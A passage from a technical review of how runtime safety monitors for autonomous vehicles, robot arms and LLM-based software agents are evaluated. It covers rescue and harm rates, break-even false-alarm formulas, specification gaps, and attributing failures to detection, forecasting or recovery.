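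The car in the main experiment was also far from roadworthy. Even C5 in default traffic crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres without the monitor. The researchers used an immature controller because they needed enough crashes to count. They present the result as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is in real vehicles. They also trained only one network. Another training run, with different random choices, might have produced a controller whose remaining hazards the monitor handled better.

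False alarms could not cause crashes in this experiment, because the monitor could trigger braking only in the last two seconds of runs already known to end in a crash. With C5 in default traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm on 0.6 per cent of safe time steps, or about one every 17 seconds at ten steps per second. The replays leave out any rear-end collisions that braking at every false alarm would cause. With twice as many vehicles, the false-alarm rate doubled between C1 and C5, so counting those collisions could have made retraining look worse.

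The two-second limit may also have kept the monitor from preventing some crashes, because a car that began braking three seconds before impact might have avoided some that it could not avoid by braking at two.

The crash rate with the monitor is partly calculated, because the researchers ended each run after a rescue and did not see what the car would have done next. They multiplied the controller's crash rate by one minus the coverage measured on that same controller. The result is a fair estimate of the crash rate over a longer drive if the hazards after a rescue resemble those before it, but a car that has just stopped in the middle of a junction may face different ones.

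No direct replication appears to have been published. The nearest experiment, in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), changed the simulated vehicle instead of retraining its controller. When the shield, a monitor that overrides unsafe actions, was left unchanged, collisions occurred mainly where the vehicle was heavy or its brakes were weak. Updating the shield's parameters eliminated the collisions, but the shield then intervened more often when the brakes were weak.

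This supports the point that a monitor can become outdated even if it doesn't change. But the remedy was simple because the researchers knew the new mass and braking force. When a neural network is retrained, engineers have no comparable numbers to enter into the monitor.

### Rescues and harms

Many driving studies report only total crashes with and without intervention. *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors* (2022) simulated 1,000 variations of a scenario in which another vehicle cuts in. A controller trained to reduce risk lowered the accident rate from 56.5 to 12.8 per cent. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a monitor that triggered braking cut the collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent in simulations with the same random seeds.

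Both are large improvements, but a lower total can still include accidents that the safety system caused. The cut-in figures amount to 437 fewer accidents in 1,000 episodes. The controller could have prevented 437 accidents and caused none, or prevented 487 and caused 50. Engineers need to know which, because accidents that the safety system caused may need a different repair and may become more common on roads with fewer hazards.

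There are also crashes that no monitor could prevent. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, tested a LiDAR braking monitor and counted a miss only if an ideal system could have avoided the collision. When a vehicle ahead braked, their monitor missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, or about 0.05 per cent. When something crossed the car's path, the monitor commanded braking in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable cases and did not in the other 24 per cent. None of its interventions caused a collision. Excluding unavoidable crashes measures the monitor more fairly, but the vehicle's accident rate has to include them because passengers are exposed to them too.

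Reruns also make it possible to judge the quality of an alarm separately from the quality of the response. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated household robot that commits to a sequence of movements before its controller looks at the scene again. A monitor compared the camera images with what the planned movements should have produced. At the first alarm, the researchers saved the state of the simulation and tried several ways of revising the plan from that point.

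Replacing all of the remaining plan gave a rescue rate of 13.2 per cent and a harm rate of 6.8 per cent. Keeping more of the old plan when the alarm was weak raised the rescue rate to 16.9 per cent and lowered the harm rate to 2.8 per cent. Both methods used the same alarms, so the difference came from the response. In separate runs without artificial disturbances, the full system raised the success rate from 61.4 to 68.9 per cent.

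Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, worked out when the rescues outweigh the harms. Let π be the share of episodes that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and s the share of otherwise successful episodes that it spoils. Then:

change in success rate = π × r − (1 − π) × s

Intervention raises the success rate only if π, the controller's failure rate without intervention, is greater than s ÷ (r + s), where r is the share of failures that intervention turns into successes and s is the share of successes it turns into failures. If r is 30 per cent and s is 10 per cent, the controller has to fail more than a quarter of the time for intervention to help.

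The experiment used software agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. A second model predicted failure and either undid the agent's latest action or added a warning. It predicted well, with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example from a failed run gets a higher risk score than one from a successful run, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

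Despite this accuracy, undoing actions cut one agent's success rate on a set of research questions from 64 to 38 per cent. Another agent's rate stayed at 70.3 per cent, largely because it coped better with the interruption. The researchers calculated that even perfect predictions would have added only 4 to 8 percentage points.

In a simulated household where one agent failed about 89 per cent of the time, a pilot of 50 tasks gave a rescue rate of 12 per cent and a spoiling rate of 56 per cent. These rates put the break-even failure rate at 82 per cent. Because the agent failed more often than that, the formula predicted a small gain, and the full test of 202 tasks showed a gain of 2.8 percentage points. The spoiling rate is a rough estimate, since the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in each run. The formula applies to any monitor whose interventions can both rescue and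 spoil an episode, although these tests involved no vehicles.

### The last recoverable moment

An alarm can help only if it arrives while the available fallback can still work. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset from simulated and real robots that marks the latest time at which intervening is still useful. The robots move objects resting on a carrier, and the load can slip if they move too fast.

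*RESCUE*, published in October 2026, describes a way to estimate this limit by restarting failed episodes many times. The researchers used two neural networks, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They recorded 1,562 ordinary episodes, including 262 failures, and saved the complete state of the robot and its controller every eight or ten time steps. They then started 128,340 new runs, which they call branches, from 10,083 of these saved states.

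Each branch tested one of two responses. Either the controller continued, or a scripted recovery froze the arm, released anything it was holding, moved the arm back and returned control to the network. Small random disturbances to the arm's movements made the branches differ, so the share that succeeded gave an estimate of the chance of success.

The researchers call a state recoverable if at least one available response has a 50 per cent chance or better of completing the task before the original deadline. The last recoverable moment, which they call the recoverability horizon, is the latest saved state that meets this condition:

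last recoverable moment = max { t : Vₜ ≥ 0.5 }

Here Vₜ is the chance of success at step t with the best available response. The estimate is deliberately cautious, so a state counts as recoverable only if at least three of four branches from it succeed. Near the boundary, the researchers ran 16 branches and required at least ten to succeed. In one failed episode, the last recoverable saved state was at step 48. By the next one, at step 56, the chance of success had dropped too low.

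OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 episodes on tasks with altered conditions. The result for those failures depended heavily on the response:

| Available response | Failures with a recoverable moment | Median last recoverable moment |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 14 of 66 | Step 44 |
| Scripted recovery | 33 of 66 | Step 64 |
| Either | 34 of 66 | Step 64 |

In the other 32 failures, an alarm at any saved state would have come too late or had no adequate response to trigger. Counting all 66 failures against the monitor would therefore include episodes that even a perfect alarm could not have rescued with these responses. With a better recovery procedure, an alarm could prevent some of those 32 failures, which would then count as misses.

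The last recoverable moment often came before anything visibly went wrong. In episodes where the robot dropped the object, that moment came a median of 34 steps before the drop when the robot could only continue. A monitor that waits for a drop would usually raise the alarm too late.

Scripted recovery did not always help. With π0.5, 25 of 55 failures had a recoverable moment under either response, but the median recoverable moment came earlier with scripted recovery, at step 70 instead of step 90. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding strong disturbances to its movements, scripted recovery reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. Letting go of an object is a poor response if the robot was about to place it correctly.

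The label also depends on the deadline. For π0.5, giving the robot a fresh time allowance after the intervention changed the label of 29 of the 55 failures. In a more detailed test of 20 failures, the chance of rescue fell and later rose again in eight of them under scripted recovery. The researchers therefore define the horizon as the latest recoverable state, without assuming that every earlier state was recoverable.

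Comparing runs with and without intervention requires an accurate restart. The researchers replayed 3,000 saved states with the same random seeds, and the robot's joints followed the recorded path exactly every time. But matching joint movements did not prove that the controller had received the same sensor input. A stricter test revealed that the branches for one group of tasks had received the wrong input, so the researchers corrected the error and reran the affected episodes.

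### The break-even false-alarm rate

An alarm that comes in time may still do more harm than good. To compare the harm with the benefit, the researchers considered a third response, stop-and-reset, in which the robot abandons the attempt, someone or something restores the scene, and the robot starts again. They measured all losses in resets and weighted time so that a typical successful attempt counts as 0.1 resets.

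A correct alarm saves time. The failed attempt would have needed a reset anyway, so the monitor saves only the steps that the robot would have wasted before the deadline:

saving per correct alarm = c × (T_fail − t_hit)

Here c is the cost of one step, T_fail the length of a failed attempt and t_hit the time of the correct alarm.

A false alarm throws away an attempt that would have succeeded. It costs one reset, plus the expected cost A of completing the task from a fresh start. Against this, the robot no longer spends the time it needed to finish the interrupted attempt:

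cost per false alarm = 1 + A − c × (T_success − t_false)

T_success is how long the interrupted attempt would have taken, and t_false is the time of the false alarm. Let π again be the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and f the share of successful attempts that the monitor interrupts. The monitor breaks even when its total savings equal its total costs:

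π × d × (saving per correct alarm) = (1 − π) × f × (cost per false alarm)

Solving for f gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × d × c(T_fail − t_hit) ÷ [1 + A − c(T_success − t_false)]

This applies the general cost threshold to whole attempts, so f is a rate per successful attempt and not per camera frame.

An ideal detector would catch every failure at the first step, so d is 1 and t_hit is 0. For OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7 per cent of attempts failed, each failure lasted 220 steps and cost about 0.227 resets in time, and A was 0.297. If false alarms come just before the robot would have finished, then:

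f* = 0.159 × 0.227 ÷ 1.297 = 2.8 per cent

False alarms that come earlier waste less time, which raises the limit on them to as much as 3.3 per cent. For π0.5, which failed less often, the limit is 2.0 to 2.4 per cent. Even a monitor that detected every failure could therefore interrupt only about two or three of every 100 successful attempts before it wasted more time than it saved, because each false alarm wastes several times as much time as a correct alarm saves.

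The real monitors had less room for error. One raised an alarm when the robot's hand had barely moved for some time. It caught 88 per cent of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but on average only at step 133. The expected results for 1,000 attempts are:

| | Number | Resets saved or lost per alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 121 | 0.09 saved | 11 saved |
| False alarms | 63 | 1.24 lost | 78 lost |

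The monitor lost about seven times as much as it saved. Its false-alarm rate was 7.25 per cent, and it needed a rate of 1.0 per cent to break even. The researchers had set the alarm threshold to give 5 per cent on separate validation data, which is still five times the break-even rate. After allowing for repeated attempts, using the monitor increased the loss per completed task by the equivalent of 0.084 resets, or about 28 per cent.

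### Fifteen verdicts against the monitors

The researchers compared five monitors with never intervening on several test sets, and none of the 15 comparisons showed a gain. The same monitors passed 61 of 75 checks on conventional measures of detection and timing. A monitor passed only if its 95 per cent confidence interval lay entirely on the favourable side of the comparison, so failing to show a gain does not mean that a monitor did harm. The test sets also overlap, so the 15 results are not independent.

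The conventional scores looked good partly because every failure in *RESCUE* was a timeout at step 220. Failed attempts lasted longer than successful ones, so a count of elapsed steps separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. On the early part of each episode alone, the AUROC of the monitor that checked for lack of movement fell from 0.98 to 0.64. A timer with no sensors, set to stop every attempt at step 168, required 0.004 more resets per task than never intervening, compared with 0.084 more for the monitor.

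When alarms triggered scripted recovery instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor showed a clear benefit on the two main test sets. Thresholds chosen directly to minimize cost produced no alarms on new data in five of eight cases.

Intervention can still be worthwhile. In three of six evaluations on the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one monitor that read the network's internal signals had a lower cost than never intervening. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per task, in a setting where 34 per cent of attempts failed. The failure rate matters so much because the factor π ÷ (1 − π) in the formula rises from 0.16 when 13.7 per cent of attempts fail to 0.52 when 34 per cent do.

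### Adding harm to the calculation

Terrosi and colleagues counted crashes but excluded the effects of false alarms. *RESCUE* includes those effects, but its failures only wasted time and caused no injuries or damage. The conclusion could be different for a robot that might drop a pan of hot oil.

The following calculation is an extension of the formula and not a result from the paper. Let H be the harm from a failure that runs its course, measured in resets, and let w be the share of correct alarms that come early enough to prevent it. Each correct alarm then saves an additional w × H on average. The cost of a fresh attempt also rises, by H × π ÷ (1 − π), because the new attempt may itself fail and cause harm. The break-even rate becomes:

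f* = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × d × [c(T_fail − t_hit) + w × H] ÷ [1 + A + H × π ÷ (1 − π) − c(T_success − t_false)]

With the figures for OpenVLA-OFT and the monitor that watched for lack of movement, this gives:

| Harm per failure, in resets | Ideal detector | Monitor, all correct alarms prevent harm | Monitor, half do | Monitor, one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 13% | 11% | 5.9% | 1.9% |
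| 10 | 56% | 50% | 25% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 93% | 82% | 41% | 8.2% |

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25 per cent. If every correct alarm prevents the harm, the monitor is worth using once the damage from a failure exceeds the equivalent of about 0.6 resets. If a reset takes a worker one minute, that is 36 seconds of labour, which almost any breakage would exceed. The case against this monitor therefore depends on assuming that failures are harmless.

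If only half the correct alarms come early enough to prevent the harm, the monitor is worth having only when the harm is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a reset. If one in ten does, the harm must be more than about 32 times as bad. If fewer than about 8 per cent do, the monitor is not worth having however serious the harm is, because it prevents harm in a smaller share of failed attempts than the share of successful attempts it interrupts. Each interrupted success leads to another attempt that could harm people.

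If a false alarm has probability q of causing the same harm as a failure, each one adds q × H in expected harm. This matters little for a robot that fails in one attempt out of seven, unless q is large, but much more for a car, because cars rarely encounter hazards.

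## Simulation studies that sort missed hazards by cause

A rerun shows whether an intervention would have changed the outcome, but not why a monitor raised no alarm. To learn why, researchers have to review the failures and identify the step that went wrong. The studies that have done this define failure and count causes differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

### Two pedestrians outside the monitor's rule

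Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor called FAME on a pedestrian detector in the CARLA driving simulator. The detector, a neural network named YOLOv4, gives each object in the camera image a label and a confidence score. The monitor reads these outputs and checks one rule:

*An object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames while it remains there.*

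The researchers wrote the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time, and software translated the rule into the monitor's code. The monitor only keeps a running count of recent frames, so it used less than 0.1 per cent of the computing time the detector needed.

The test had 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or street furniture that partly hid the pedestrian. The detector broke the requirement in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor flagged 29 of them. In one flagged run, low sun saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor, which tracks objects over time, raised an alarm because the pedestrian had vanished without leaving the area.

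The detector raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is 0 to 3.6 per cent of runs. Yang and Wang give no false-alarm figure for the 69 difficult runs in which the detector met the requirement, though false alarms seem more likely there.

In the two runs that the monitor missed, the detector had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule covers only confidence and consistency, so the monitor had nothing to flag. Yang and Wang call this "a specification gap, not a monitor failure". As a guide to the repair, that is right, because engineers need to change the rule and not the code. As a way of counting, it changes the result a good deal:

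| Counting rule | Misses | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every failure | 2 of 31 | 6.5% | 1.8–20.7% |
| Exclude specification gaps | 0 of 29 | 0% | 0–11.7% |

The intervals use Wilson's method. If specification gaps don't count as misses, any monitor that applies its rule correctly has a miss rate of zero, even if the rule covers only pedestrians in red coats. The rate then measures only whether the monitor's code works, not whether the car is safe. A pedestrian whom the detector mistakes for a statue is in as much danger as one it overlooks. A safety case therefore needs the first row, where the true miss rate could be as high as one in five.

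Yang and Wang suggest closing the gap with a new rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. This is easy to check in the simulator, which records which objects are pedestrians. On the road, the monitor has no such ground truth, so it could not apply the rule as written. It would need other evidence, such as a LiDAR return from something standing in the lane, which would justify braking whether the object was a person or a statue.

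### When the test and the monitor share a rule

Yang and Wang found the 31 failures by logging every case in which the detector's output broke the requirement, which is nearly the same as the rule the monitor checks. Read literally, the requirement covers only objects that the detector has classified as pedestrians, so a person labelled as a statue from the start would never break it. The two missed runs presumably counted as failures because Yang and Wang used the simulator's own labels. If so, the test and the monitor applied the same rule to the same scores, but the test used the true labels and the monitor used the detector's. The monitor could then miss a failure only where those labels differed.

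This choice makes the monitor look better than it is, because it leaves out hazards unrelated to confidence scores. A detector can recognise a pedestrian with a score of 0.95 while the software miscalculates the distance, or the planner can fail to account for a pedestrian the detector has found. If the difficult runs had also contained nine such hazards, the same monitor would have missed 11 of 40 hazards, or 28 per cent.

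The count also includes failures that may have endangered nobody. In one run a mailbox hid up to 40 per cent of a pedestrian on the pavement, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames before recovering. Yang and Wang argue that such a brief drop could matter if the car were deciding whether to turn at the time. But if ten of the 29 detected failures were harmless, the monitor would have missed 2 of the remaining 21 failures, or nearly 10 per cent.

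The researchers recorded whether an alarm occurred and did not test a fallback, so an alarm too late to prevent a collision would still count as a detection. The experiment is good evidence that glare and partial occlusion change a detector's scores in ways that a monitor using very little computation can detect, but weak evidence about how many dangerous situations such a monitor would miss.

### Faults that no physical safety check describes

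In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, the specification gap covers a whole class of faults. A simulated car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal before a budget ran out. The researchers inserted faults into its high-level commands. Some faults made the car skip a checkpoint or reach it late, some sent it towards or into a restricted zone, and others delayed it until it could no longer finish. The researchers tested each method in 108 runs, with the same layouts and fault schedules.

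| Monitor | Mission faults detected | Missions completed | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% | 0 |
| Physical safety, predicted ahead | 0% | 48% | 2.8 |
| Physical safety, Simplex design | 0% | 44% | 1.4 |
| Collision avoidance (ORCA) | 0% | 40% | 49.6 |
| Current state of the mission | 41% | 44% | 30.3 |
| Physical safety and mission, predicted ahead | 59% | 73% | 5.4 |

The three monitors of physical safety detected no mission faults because their rules do not cover checkpoints, zones or budgets. More runs would not change this result. The collision-avoidance method still triggered about 50 fallbacks per run, so its activity alone would not have shown an engineer that it was missing mission faults.

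Many of these faults are not hazards in the usual sense, since nobody is hurt when a car skips a checkpoint. Entering a restricted zone could be more serious if people were working there. The miss rate of zero therefore doesn't apply to accidents.

The monitor that checked only the current state of the mission detected 41 per cent of the faults, yet the car completed no more missions than it did with no monitor. The researchers explain that the monitor often intervened after the car's chances of finishing had already fallen sharply. The new monitor predicts the next few steps and rejects a command if any of them would make the mission impossible or the car unsafe.

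### Did detection fail, or recovery?

With the new monitor, 30 runs still failed, and the researchers conclude that the main reason was limited recovery rather than limited detection. In their overlapping counts, described earlier, all 30 runs had an insufficient fallback and nine had late or absent detection. The other categories describe how the run ended (24 involved a physical safety failure and six a restricted zone) or its circumstances, such as a hard checkpoint layout (18 runs) and a fault that persisted (18) or partly cleared (12).

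The figure of 30 out of 30 is less informative than it looks. A run seems to be classed as "insufficient" if it failed and the fallback had fired at some point. Since the fallback fired more than five times in an average run, nearly any failed run would qualify. The fallback fired, perhaps in response to nearby traffic, even in the nine runs where the monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all. Its lack of success in those nine runs is poor evidence that a better fallback would have prevented the failures.

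Another experiment in the same paper is more useful, because it changed how far ahead the monitor looked and kept the fallback the same:

| Steps predicted ahead | Future faults detected | Missions completed | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 52% | 16.8 |
| 2 | 94% | 54% | 15.4 |
| 4 | 86% | 72% | 5.2 |
| 6 | 78% | 73% | 5.5 |
| 8 | 75% | 73% | 5.5 |

Going from two steps to four raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points, although the monitor detected fewer faults. (Detection here is a different measure from the 59 per cent above.) In many of the two-step runs, the fallback had failed because the alarm came too late. An analyst who saw only the two-step results, with their high detection rate, might have blamed the fallback.

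Looking more than four steps ahead gave earlier warnings but almost no improvement. This supports the researchers' conclusion for the version they recommend, since the fallback could only slow the car and keep it in its lane.

The detection rate of 59 per cent also seems hard to reconcile with nine detection failures. It implies that the monitor missed the fault in about 44 of the 108 runs, and at least 35 of those must have ended well. The likely explanation is that many faults did no harm, because the car completed 44 per cent of its missions with no monitor. That leaves about 60 runs in which it needed help. If the monitor caused no failures itself, the results for those runs are roughly:

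| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mission saved | 30 | 50% |
| Failed despite timely detection | 21 | 35% |
| Failed with late or no detection | 9 | 15% |

On this estimate, the miss rate for faults that mattered was 15 per cent rather than 41 per cent. Recovery failed more than twice as often as detection, so the researchers' conclusion is probably right, but detection was still a substantial part of the problem. Allowing only for sampling error, detection failures could account for 17 to 48 per cent of the 30 failed runs. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs came from only three checkpoint layouts and three random seeds.

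It is also unclear why 24 of the failures involved physical safety, which the new monitor checks as well. Other vehicles may have hit the slowed car in dense traffic, or the same collisions may have happened without the monitor. The researchers do not report how many unmonitored runs ended in such collisions, so their figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

Most of this evidence comes from a planner that followed fixed rules, not a learned controller, and the researchers created its errors by hand. Popov and Strigini's objection to inserted design faults applies here, since a learned planner may go wrong in other ways. The researchers also ran a small pilot with a neural network trained for motorway driving, without retraining it. Over 36 runs per method, the network completed 28 per cent of its missions without a monitor, 25 per cent with a physical-safety monitor and 75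 per cent with the new monitor. The specification gap therefore appeared with a learned controller too, but there is no breakdown of causes for those runs.

### Sorting collisions by the first stage that failed

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* uses the other counting rule, assigning each failure of four learned planners once, to the earliest stage that went wrong. Each planner detects the road users around the car, forecasts their movements and plans the car's path for the next three seconds. A collision can then have one of three causes:

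1. The planner did not detect the object.
2. It detected the object but forecast its movement wrongly.
3. Detection and forecast were both right, but the plan was wrong.

The published counts combine the second and third causes, so they do not show whether bad forecasts or bad plans were more common.

This breakdown comes from recordings of real drives, not a simulator. A "collision" means the planned path would have come within one metre of where a road user actually went. No car followed these plans, and a real driver or pedestrian might have reacted if one had. Between 7 and 8 per cent of the plans met the definition, which shows how broad it is.

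The monitor is a small neural network that reads the planner's internal signals and the predicted positions of other road users. The researchers set its threshold so that it flagged 10 per cent of the safe moments.

| Planner | Collisions | Object undetected | Of these, monitor caught | Object detected | Of these, monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 376 | 40 (10.6%) | 17.5% | 320 (85.1%) | 78.8% |
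| VAD | 463 | 96 (20.7%) | 75.0% | 328 (70.8%) | 69.8% |
| GenAD | 457 | 58 (12.7%) | 63.8% | 374 (81.8%) | 77.0% |
| SparseDrive | 445 | 58 (13.0%) | 77.6% | 358 (80.4%) | 72.9% |

The remaining 4 to 8 per cent involved debris and other objects that the detection benchmark doesn't cover.

A monitor that relies on the planner's own signals can miss the objects the planner fails to detect, but whether it does depends on what information the planner passes on. UniAD passes on only the road users it is tracking, so the monitor had no position for anything else, and it caught only seven of the 40 collisions with undetected objects. VAD and SparseDrive pass on their 100 most confident candidate objects. With these planners, the monitor caught a slightly larger share of the collisions with undetected objects than of the others. An object whose score was too low to count as detected may still have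 been among the candidates, which would explain how the monitor found it.

Most of the monitor's misses had nothing to do with overlooked objects. Multiplying out the figures in the table gives these totals:

| Planner | Missed, object undetected | Missed, object detected | Undetected objects' share of these misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 33 | 68 | 33% |
| VAD | 24 | 99 | 20% |
| GenAD | 21 | 86 | 20% |
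| SparseDrive | 13 | 97 | 12% |

Even a perfect object detector would leave at least two-thirds of these misses, unless better detection also improved the forecasts and plans. Adding a second sensor to remove the blind spot would address only a minority of the misses.

The shares also depend on what counts as a detection. GenAD's published version labels trucks, buses and trailers as cars. The researchers accepted those labels as detections because a truck labelled as a car is still an obstacle. If they had required the right class, the share of undetected objects would have risen from 12.7 to 32.4 per cent, even though the planner would have driven the same way.

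UniAD's share of 10.6 per cent may be too low for a different reason. The researchers left out 1,369 of 6,019 moments because UniAD was tracking no vehicles, so the monitor had nothing to score. Some of those moments may have contained a vehicle that UniAD had overlooked, which is the kind of failure the first category is meant to count.

The 376 to 463 collisions per planner came from only 67 to 115 separate episodes, so the samples are smaller than they look. The recordings give about two moments per second, and one dangerous approach produces several colliding plans in a row. The threshold was also very permissive. Flagging 10 per cent of safe moments means a false alarm about every five seconds on average, although many would come in clusters. A threshold that allowed fewer false alarms would miss more hazards, perhaps with a different mix of causes.

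### What an earliest-stage label leaves out

The three causes explain why the planner produced a bad plan, but not why the monitor failed to flag it. An earlier failure makes a later one more likely but not certain. The monitor still caught many collisions whose first error was an undetected object.

Monitors of software agents show a similar pattern. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) made five changes to the behaviour of each of 100 programs, chosen so that the existing tests still passed. Language models then had to find the altered code and describe what had changed, with a separate score for each task. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.43 out of 1 for finding the code and 0.60 for describing the change. When the researchers organised the evidence for it, the first score rose to 0.57 but the second stayed the same, whereas an analyst who blamed every miss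 on the earliest failed stage would have expected both to rise. The separate scores reveal this difference, but they do not show what share of misses occurred at each stage.

Crashes that remain after an intervention are harder still to assign. In the simulated tests of UniAD where the collision monitor could brake, the scenarios were of three types, with 50 runs of each scenario:

| Scenario | Runs | Collisions without monitor | Collisions with monitor |
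|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary object | 500 | 36.6% | 0.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 250 | 70.0% | 14.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 250 | 85.2% | 55.6% |

Of the 179 remaining collisions, 139 (78 per cent) involved oncoming vehicles. Braking could have prevented at least 30 of these, given a different alarm, because a simpler version of the monitor, which read only the planner's internal signals and used the same brakes, had a lower collision rate of 43.6 per cent in these scenarios. The other 109 could be missed hazards, late alarms or failures of the fallback, where no braking could prevent the crash because an oncoming vehicle can still hit a stopped car. The researchers do not separate these causes.

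### A braking request that lost to the network's plan

Sometimes the monitor detects the hazard in time and another part of the software overrules it, as happened with the crossing animals in *AutoAgent0*. The monitor there used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for the minimum distance to other road users. The software scored its braking request against the driving network's own plan, using this formula:

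score = (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × lane keeping) ÷ 12

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The score drops to zero if the software predicts a collision within about 1.5 seconds, and there are further checks for pedestrians and for leaving the road.

Progress counts for five-twelfths of the score, which puts braking at a disadvantage. A car travelling at 5 metres per second that brakes at 4 m/s² stops after 3.1 metres, but the formula measures progress against 20 metres over the four-second plan. Braking therefore scores about 0.16 for progress and 0.65 overall. If the scoring software predicts no danger, the network's plan to continue scores 1 and is chosen over the braking request.

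The monitor can therefore override the network's plan only when the scoring software has found something wrong with that plan. If the scorer overlooks a hazard, the system does not respond to it even if the monitor detected it, so two checks that appear independent work as a single check. In Koopman and Wagner's monitor/actuator pair, the monitor cannot be overruled in this way.

A crash of this kind is easy to misclassify. An investigator with only a record of the car's movements would see no braking and might conclude that the monitor had missed the animals. The investigator would need a log of the monitor's requests to see that it had detected them.

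The researchers imposed the scoring rule on all six alternative methods they compared with their own system. *AutoAgent0* itself rejects any plan that scores below 0.43 and can also hold the car still, as it did for the animals. Some of the alternative methods' failures may therefore come from how the researchers connected those methods. The researchers illustrate the problem with one encounter and do not report how often requests were overruled. In another encounter, with a pedestrian in the lane, the car with the same distance-based monitor finished without a collision.

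### Replacing one stage at a time

Labels such as "insufficient fallback" are an analyst's judgement about a failure. A stronger method is to change one stage, rerun the test and count how many failures disappear. *AutoAgent0* does this on 200 simulated routes. The researchers started with a driving network called SparseDriveV2, added one part of their system at a time, and finally gave the complete system the simulator's true positions of surrounding objects.

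| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With a monitor that checks plans and a cautious fallback | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better information about the scene as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Complete system with the true scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The monitor prevented nearly four-fifths of the collisions but slightly reduced the number of successful routes, because a car that can only brake may never get past an obstacle. Better information about the scene reduced collisions and increased the number of successful routes. Recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or driving around an obstacle, raised the success rate again but nearly tripled the collisions, because a car that moves past an obstacle can hit something that a stopped car would not.

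The researchers call perception the main remaining bottleneck. When the controller was given the true scene, the share of unsuccessful routes fell from 16.6 to 9.7 per cent, so errors in perception accounted for about 42 per cent of the remaining failures. They may well be the largest single cause, but more than half of the failures persisted with perfect perception, and collisions fell by only about a quarter.

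A weakness of this method is that the gain attributed to each stage depends on the order of the changes. Better scene information added 14 percentage points when the car could only brake in response to danger. If the researchers had added the recovery manoeuvres first, that gain might have been different, because knowing exactly where an obstacle is helps more when the car can drive around it. To separate the two effects, they would also have needed to test the recovery manoeuvres without the better scene information.

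## Comparisons of monitors at a fixed false-alarm rate

Almost any monitor catches more hazards if its threshold is low enough, so an engineer choosing between two monitors also has to compare their false alarms. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* reports tests in which, for every 100 safety-critical plans, one monitor caught 99 and raised about 231 false alarms, while another caught 92 and raised about 36. The first monitor is better only if a miss does at least 28 times as much harm as a false alarm.

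Researchers can compare monitors by setting them all to the same false-alarm rate. They adjust each monitor's threshold until it flags, say, 5 per cent of situations known to be safe, then count how many dangerous situations it flags at that threshold. The monitors' scores don't need a common scale, so this method can compare a monitor that uses a time in seconds with one that uses the output of a neural network.

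Researchers could also fix the detection rate and compare monitors by their false-alarm rates. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a threshold that guarantees a chosen detection rate, on the grounds that a miss is often worse than a false alarm.

### What 5 per cent per frame means

At ten judgements a second, a monitor that flags 5 per cent of safe frames raises a false alarm every two seconds on average, or 1,800 an hour. Passengers would find even the monitor with a 1 per cent rate described earlier unusable, and this one raises five times as many false alarms. Researchers use such high rates partly because their test sets are small, and 50,000 frames are too few to measure a rate of one in a million.

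A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several flagged frames in a row. But a shadow that triggers one false flag usually stays in view for a while and triggers more. If the false flags come in blocks of ten, there are 180 blocks an hour, and a rule of three in a row removes none of them. If the flags occurred independently, the same rule would reduce false alarms to about one every 14 minutes.

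A fixed rate per frame can also make a useless monitor look good. Suppose a monitor ignores its sensors and flags 5 per cent of frames at random. The probability that it flags at least one of the n frames before a crash is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For two seconds at ten frames per second, n is 20 and the probability is 64 per cent. At 20 frames per second, the probability rises to 87 per cent. If researchers count a single flag as a detection, they will credit this monitor with catching most crashes.

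### Four monitors on the same driving software

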